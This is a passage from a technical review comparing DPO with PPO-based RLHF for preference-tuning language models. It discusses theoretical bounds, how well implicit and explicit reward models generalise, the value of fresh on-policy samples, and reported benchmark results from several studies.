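Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared how much data the two methods need. Their bounds concern the true reward that the final policy loses relative to the best policy, not ranking accuracy. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Leaving out constants and the cost of regularisation itself, the loss from limited data is of order

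√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

If both dimensions are 1,000 and β is 0.1, the two expressions are equal at 100,000 pairs. RLHF has the smaller loss below that number and DPO above it. A developer can also tune β to the amount of data. The best β for DPO is proportional to √(d_P / n), which makes its bound √(d_P / n), and the method with fewer dimensions then has the advantage.

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward is not linear. RLHF then has an additional error that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO can shrink its corresponding error by lowering β as the data grow. This agrees with the row of the earlier table in which only the reward model is too limited.

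They suggest that RLHF has the advantage for language models because n is usually smaller than d. But rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, and √(d/n) exceeds 1 whenever n is below d. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore allows the largest possible loss, so it is of little use for models with billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs.

### Is generating harder than judging?

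A popular explanation for the gap is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. A separate reward model only has to score answers, while DPO trains one network to both score and generate them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, supports this explanation. It finds that good answers are generally harder to generate than to tell apart from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO loss takes a larger model. It also attributes the gap partly to the large vocabulary and its many rare tokens, which make learning from token probabilities inefficient.

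Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accept that generating a correct answer can be harder than recognising one, but deny that this makes the implicit reward less accurate. The implicit reward measures a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a correct answer can score well and still be very improbable. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still need around 45 million attempts to produce one, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

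To test this, Razin and colleagues used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B.

| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
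|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, even though its policy generated no valid routes, including for the networks in its training data. This refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate correct responses before its implicit reward can identify them. It does not refute the workshop study's finding about model size, because both models learned the task almost perfectly, so the experiment cannot show whether one needs more capacity. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of generating responses may also explain differences between the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

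### Dependence on surface tokens

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words in a response. Consider what one training pair does to the score of a new response. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state h at the end of the response by a vector of weights. If training adjusts only these weights, one update changes the new response's reward in proportion to

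h_new · ( h_w − h_l ),

where h_w and h_l are the hidden states for the winner and the loser. The reward rises if the model represents the new response as more like the winner than like the loser. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for "I agree" and (−1, 0) for "I disagree". An update that favours agreement moves the weights along (2, 0). A new response such as "Absolutely", with a hidden state of (0.9, 0.3), gains reward even though it shares no words with the winner.

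The implicit reward cannot generalise from one wording to another in this way. If responses are single tokens and training adjusts only the output-layer vectors that represent tokens, a DPO update changes only the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep the same odds relative to each other, so their implicit rewards stay equal and accuracy on such pairs remains at 50 per cent. Razin and colleagues prove this for any number of training steps, and also prove that the explicit reward can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones.

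For longer responses, the implicit reward can rank unseen responses less accurately than guessing. Training on one response changes the reward of another by a sum of effects over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Pairs of identical tokens push the two rewards in the same direction when their contexts are similar. Pairs of different tokens that would both be plausible in the same place tend to push the rewards in opposite directions, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the other. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

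Razin and colleagues found such a reversal with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, on training prompts and on new ones. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, while the implicit reward's fell to about 2 per cent, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Training on only eight wordings probably exaggerates the effect, because a more varied dataset would include many ways to agree.

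They then trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on ordinary preference data, either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | new UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
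| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | new RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the best evidence for the surface-token explanation. Both rewards learned RewardMATH almost perfectly, but the implicit reward did little better than guessing on similar problems from another source. A shortage of data would not explain this, since both rewards were equally accurate on new pairs from RewardMATH.

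The UltraFeedback results fit less well. Rewording or translating the responses lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points and the implicit reward's by only about 4, so the explicit reward's lead narrowed. Razin and colleagues reply that new pairs from the same dataset already differ from the training pairs mainly in their wording, which would explain why the lead was large before the responses were reworded or translated. But Lin and colleagues, whose training sets included UltraFeedback, found no such lead on familiar data. The two studies used different models, and the size of the gap may also depend on how well each team tuned the DPO runs.

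Razin and colleagues tested two other differences between the rewards, and neither accounted for the gap. The implicit reward uses the hidden states at every position in the response, not just the last, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. They therefore trained explicit models on the hidden states from every position and implicit models without a reference. They also tested reward models that are asked whether a response is good and use the probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. These generalised much like explicit models, so using a token's probability as a reward is not harmful in itself. The weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

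The success of the workshop study's proposed remedy is compatible with both this explanation and the generation explanation. The study removes the log-softmax step from the implicit reward, which leaves the raw token scores, and reports that the reward model improves. Raw scores do not have to sum to a fixed total, so raising one token's score no longer lowers the others, and paraphrases should suffer less. But the reward also no longer comes from a probability distribution over text, which could account for the improvement under the generation explanation.

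### Where the implicit reward does as well or better

The implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback beat the explicit one by 10 points on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. Their theory accounts for the explicit reward losing its advantage when the subject changes, but not for it falling behind. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward did better in nearly every test outside the training data, but they tested mainly on chat, question answering and summaries. A developer who trains on general chat and then scores code therefore has no strong reason to expect an explicit reward model to rank better.

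*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO. This implicit reward ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0 per cent. However, all five models were trained on different data, which could account for the whole gap, since the explicit models differed from one another by up to 8.1 points and the worst of them beat Tulu by only 6.5.

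*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the accuracy of implicit rewards from several DPO variants on UltraFeedback and two unseen datasets. The two variants that lost the most accuracy were DPO with added supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response and DPOP, which penalises any fall in that response's probability. Both are remedies for likelihood displacement, so keeping preferred responses probable may make the implicit reward less accurate.

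The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can also indicate which parts of a response helped or hurt. Ranking accuracy does not measure this. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the implicit reward gives feedback on individual reasoning steps when the training labels show only whether the final answer was correct. An explicit reward model for steps usually needs people or programs to label each step, which costs more.

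## Whether the gain comes from the reward model or from fresh samples

PPO scores responses with an explicit reward model and trains on text that the policy has just generated. DPO does neither, so when a PPO policy beats a DPO policy, either difference could be the cause. The two methods also use different losses, and PPO has more settings to tune. Methods that share only part of PPO's design help separate these causes.

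| Method | Explicit reward | Responses used in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | fixed pairs | DPO |
| Reward model distillation | yes | fixed pairs | margin matching |
| Online DPO | yes, or another judge | the policy's own | DPO |
| PPO | yes | the policy's own | policy gradient |

People can rarely label fresh responses during training, so a developer who wants to use them usually also needs a reward model or an AI judge. But a reward model can also be used without fresh samples, as in distillation, which applies one to fixed pairs. When Fisch and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness data, single-model distillation tied with DPO. If an explicit reward adds little by itself, its main value may be in scoring text nobody has labelled.

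### Solutions that PPO excludes

Xu, Fu and colleagues (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024) give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. They prove that every policy the two-stage method can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that the two-stage method cannot produce. The first part holds because the reward-model and DPO losses are equivalent.

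For the second part, they use an example with three responses and a single label, which prefers A to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is lowest when response B has zero probability, no matter how the remaining probability is split between A and C. PPO's optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, so C, which has zero probability under the reference model, stays at zero.

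The example depends on C's reference probability being zero. A language model gives every response some probability, so the RLHF optimum can also favour C. Suppose C's reference probability is 0.1 per cent. The data contain no comparison with C, so a reward model that scores it 0.84 above A fits the label as well as any other, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy for that reward gives C a probability of 90 per cent. For language models, then, both methods allow the same solutions, as Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence result implies, and the outcome depends on which of them training finds.

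In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu, Fu and their co-authors found that DPO and the reward model both overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, which it computes on the responses the policy generates. In DPO, β acts only through the labelled pairs.

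### Good responses missing from the pairs

A response that raters would like may also fail to gain probability because no pair contains it. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This can hold exactly only under strong simplifications, because normalisation and shared weights also change the probabilities of responses outside the pairs. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the simulation, in which a missing response gained probability. The DPO loss doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of missing responses, so any change is a side effect and need not favour the good ones.

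Pan and colleagues also derive DPO's optimum directly from the data. If π_win and π_lose are the distributions of winning and losing responses, and the two responses in each pair are independent, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ( π_win(y|x) / π_lose(y|x) )^(1/β).

This formula does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the losers come from the reference policy and β is 1, the optimum is the distribution of winners, so the policy can only be as good as the winning responses.

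Their experiments support this emphasis on winners. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different pairings of them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7 per cent before this training.

| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
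| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by only 3 points. A developer can therefore fix much of DPO's coverage problem by finding better preferred responses, without adding a reward model to the training loop.

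### Trained policies compared

Xu, Fu and their co-authors compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and makes the latest policy the new reference. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for programming problems from APPS and CodeContests.

| Task and measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
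| Anthropic dialogues, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

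On the dialogues, iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO, which suggests that fresh samples account for much of PPO's advantage there. When GPT-4 compared responses from PPO and iterative DPO, it preferred PPO's 36 per cent of the time and iterative DPO's 28 per cent, and judged the rest ties. On SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness.

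Errors in a learned reward cannot explain PPO's lead on the programming tasks, because test cases decided whether a program was correct. Iterative DPO also trained on fresh samples, but on APPS it drew only five programs for each problem, and when none was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the winner. On the hardest problems, many winners were therefore programs the policy was unlikely to write.

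Ordinary DPO failed completely on CodeContests, where the model wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass over pairs of correct and incorrect programs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that theory does not guarantee how much a lower DPO loss will raise the expected reward, and this run is an extreme example.

PPO also needed careful tuning. A model trained with PPO in batches of 64 solved 18.0 per cent of introductory APPS problems, less than half its rate before training. Normalising the advantages (how far each response's score is above or below expectation) raised this to 38.1 per cent. Larger batches raised it to 42.3 per cent, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4 per cent. A badly tuned PPO baseline could therefore have made DPO look better in earlier comparisons. Even tuned PPO did not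 improve the seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, which solved 30.0 per cent of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4 per cent after.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage for PPO over DPO when they tested general assistants in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, gave both methods the same labelled pairs and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

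| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models more often worked through mathematical problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

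### The same reward model with fresher samples

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, isolated the effect of fresh samples by keeping the reward model fixed. Every update used 64 responses, but they varied how many the policy generated at a time. When it generated 64, each update used its current output, whereas when it generated 256, it had already been updated three times before training on the last 64.

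In one task, the reward favoured short responses, which were rare under the reference policy. PPO with fresher samples reached shorter responses in fewer updates. In another, the reward favoured responses of average length, which the reference policy already produced, and fresher samples made little difference. They clearly helped again when the rewarded responses were rare and the preference data also differed from the reference policy's output. Fresher samples also helped two simpler algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of ordinary user instructions.

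The reward model had learned from the same pairs in every run, so fresh samples added no information about what raters wanted. They help because the policy produces more of the responses that the reward model scores highly as training proceeds. Suppose a good kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses. A dataset of 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 responses, would contain about one example. Once training has raised the share of such answers to 1 per cent, 10,000 fresh responses would contain about 100.

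The samples do not have to be perfectly fresh. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it ignores samples that have become too different from the current policy's output. A simpler method, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring responses, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many.

*D2PO* (2024) comes closest to separating all the factors. It compares offline DPO with two methods that use a fixed reward model, online DPO and PPO. Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO but beat it in all four settings, and it generally beat PPO. PPO beat offline DPO in only two settings, with average final rewards of 24.9 against 12 and −13.2 against −17.1. In the other two, it scored 6.7 against 6.9 and −0.20 against 0.08. A reward model and fresh samples were therefore not enough for PPO to beat offline DPO reliably, while the DPO loss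 did well when trained on fresh samples.

These results differ from those of Xu, Fu and their co-authors, who found that PPO mostly beat iterative DPO. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Iterative DPO also collects new responses only between rounds, so its data become stale during each round.

Fresh losing responses are much less useful than fresh winners. Pan and colleagues analysed a form of online DPO in which the winners stay fixed and the policy generates only the losers. When β is small, the weight on each pair stays close to one half. The losers' total contribution to the gradient is then proportional to the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the winners plus a weak KL penalty. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, this version of online DPO scored 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval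 2, compared with 35.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on the same winners.

Mixing a little on-policy data into a fixed dataset can still help. When Pan and colleagues made 10 per cent of the data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent if the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent if they were poor. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain.

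### Reward models that go out of date

Fresh samples are useful only while the reward model can score them accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited preference pairs from the starting policy might not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. This can happen when the network cannot represent the raters' true reward everywhere, because the best fit to the early responses then differs from the best fit to later ones.

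Their remedy needs no new labels. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model on the original pairs, each weighted by

π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / ( π_start(y_w|x) π_start(y_l|x) ),

which counts pairs more heavily if the current policy is more likely to produce them. They also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table gives win rates against reference responses. The reward model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training pairs.

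| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | With the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning beat DPO in only three of the six settings. Only the first row averages several runs, and the largest model had to use a one-billion-parameter reward model, so the pattern across sizes may be partly accidental.

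It is also unclear how much the corrected reward contributes. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised PPO's win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them so strongly that no pair's weight can rise by more than about 0.2 per cent, and the weight of a pair that has become a million times less probable falls by only 1.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further from its starting point.

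Ackermann and colleagues stopped DPO training after 100,000 of about 278,000 summary pairs because training on all of them lowered the win rate. They suspect overfitting to the training prompts but did not test this. The labels may also have contributed. They always favoured the higher-scoring response, so widening the margin between the two responses in a pair always lowered the DPO loss, however wide the margin already was.

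### Errors in the reward and in the reference policy

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how much reward PPO and DPO each lose relative to the best policy. PPO's limit grows with the error in the reward model, while DPO's grows with the mismatch between the reference policy in the loss and the policy that generated the pairs. That second policy is often unknown when the data come from other models.

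Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) combines a preference model with the original labels. It first uses the preference model on fresh samples to estimate how often the trained policy's responses would beat the reference policy's. It then corrects this estimate using the labelled pairs, weighting the difference between each label and the model's prediction by π/π_ref. These corrections average to zero if the preference model is accurate, and they cancel the model's errors if the reference policy is accurate. The remaining bias is therefore proportional to the product of the preference model's error and the reference policy's error.

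In tests with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, DRPO's summaries beat those of DPO and PPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 57 per cent of comparisons with PPO. It was about level with DPO, which also beat PPO.

The ranking of DPO and PPO can depend on the decoding temperature. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, DPO's summaries improved relative to other methods', while PPO's got worse. Xu, Ye and their co-authors suggest that PPO did worse because it had trained on samples drawn at temperature 1. But in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, PPO did best at temperature 0. A comparison at a single temperature is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

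### Which conditions favour each method

DPO competes best with PPO when the preference pairs contain good responses similar to what the starting model already writes. On the unfiltered SafeRLHF data, DPO produced safe responses 55.4 per cent of the time when the starting model had been fine-tuned on different material. Fine-tuning that model first on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised the figure to 71.8 per cent. PPO reached 99.5 per cent without this step, so it is the better choice when the data match the model poorly. Online DPO is a reasonable alternative if the model can find good responses by sampling.

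The case for PPO is stronger when the reward is reliable, and its clearest advantage came when test cases checked the programs. With learned rewards, the benefit of a better reward model is less predictable. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged their reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, its score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, rose from 61.0 to 73.6. The resulting policy improved from 53 to 58 per cent on GSM8K, but its average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, yet the policy trained with it averaged only 61.6.

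PPO can also use prompts without labelled responses. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the test questions rose to 62 per cent, from 46 per cent before preference training. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not raise the overall average, so extra unlabelled prompts help mainly when the developer is targeting a specific task.

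DPO may be safer when labelled pairs are scarce. Ackermann and colleagues found that it did better than the online methods on small datasets and worse on large ones, probably because a reward model trained on few pairs makes more errors, which PPO then exploits.

Label noise does not clearly favour either method. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits explicit reward models with smoothing out noisy labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, which are noisy, PPO beat DPO in the experiments with Llama 2 7B but lost in those with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. PPO was very sensitive to the reward model in the Qwen experiments. If the reward model had overfitted, the policy tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens, so the researchers used a reward model trained for a single pass.

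DPO has a clear advantage when computing power is limited, because PPO spends most of its time generating text. On eight A100 chips, Ackermann and colleagues needed 42 minutes to train a one-billion-parameter reward model and 507 minutes for PPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that online DPO saves memory because it doesn't need PPO's value network. However, online DPO still has to generate text during training, so it doesn't avoid the slowest part of PPO.
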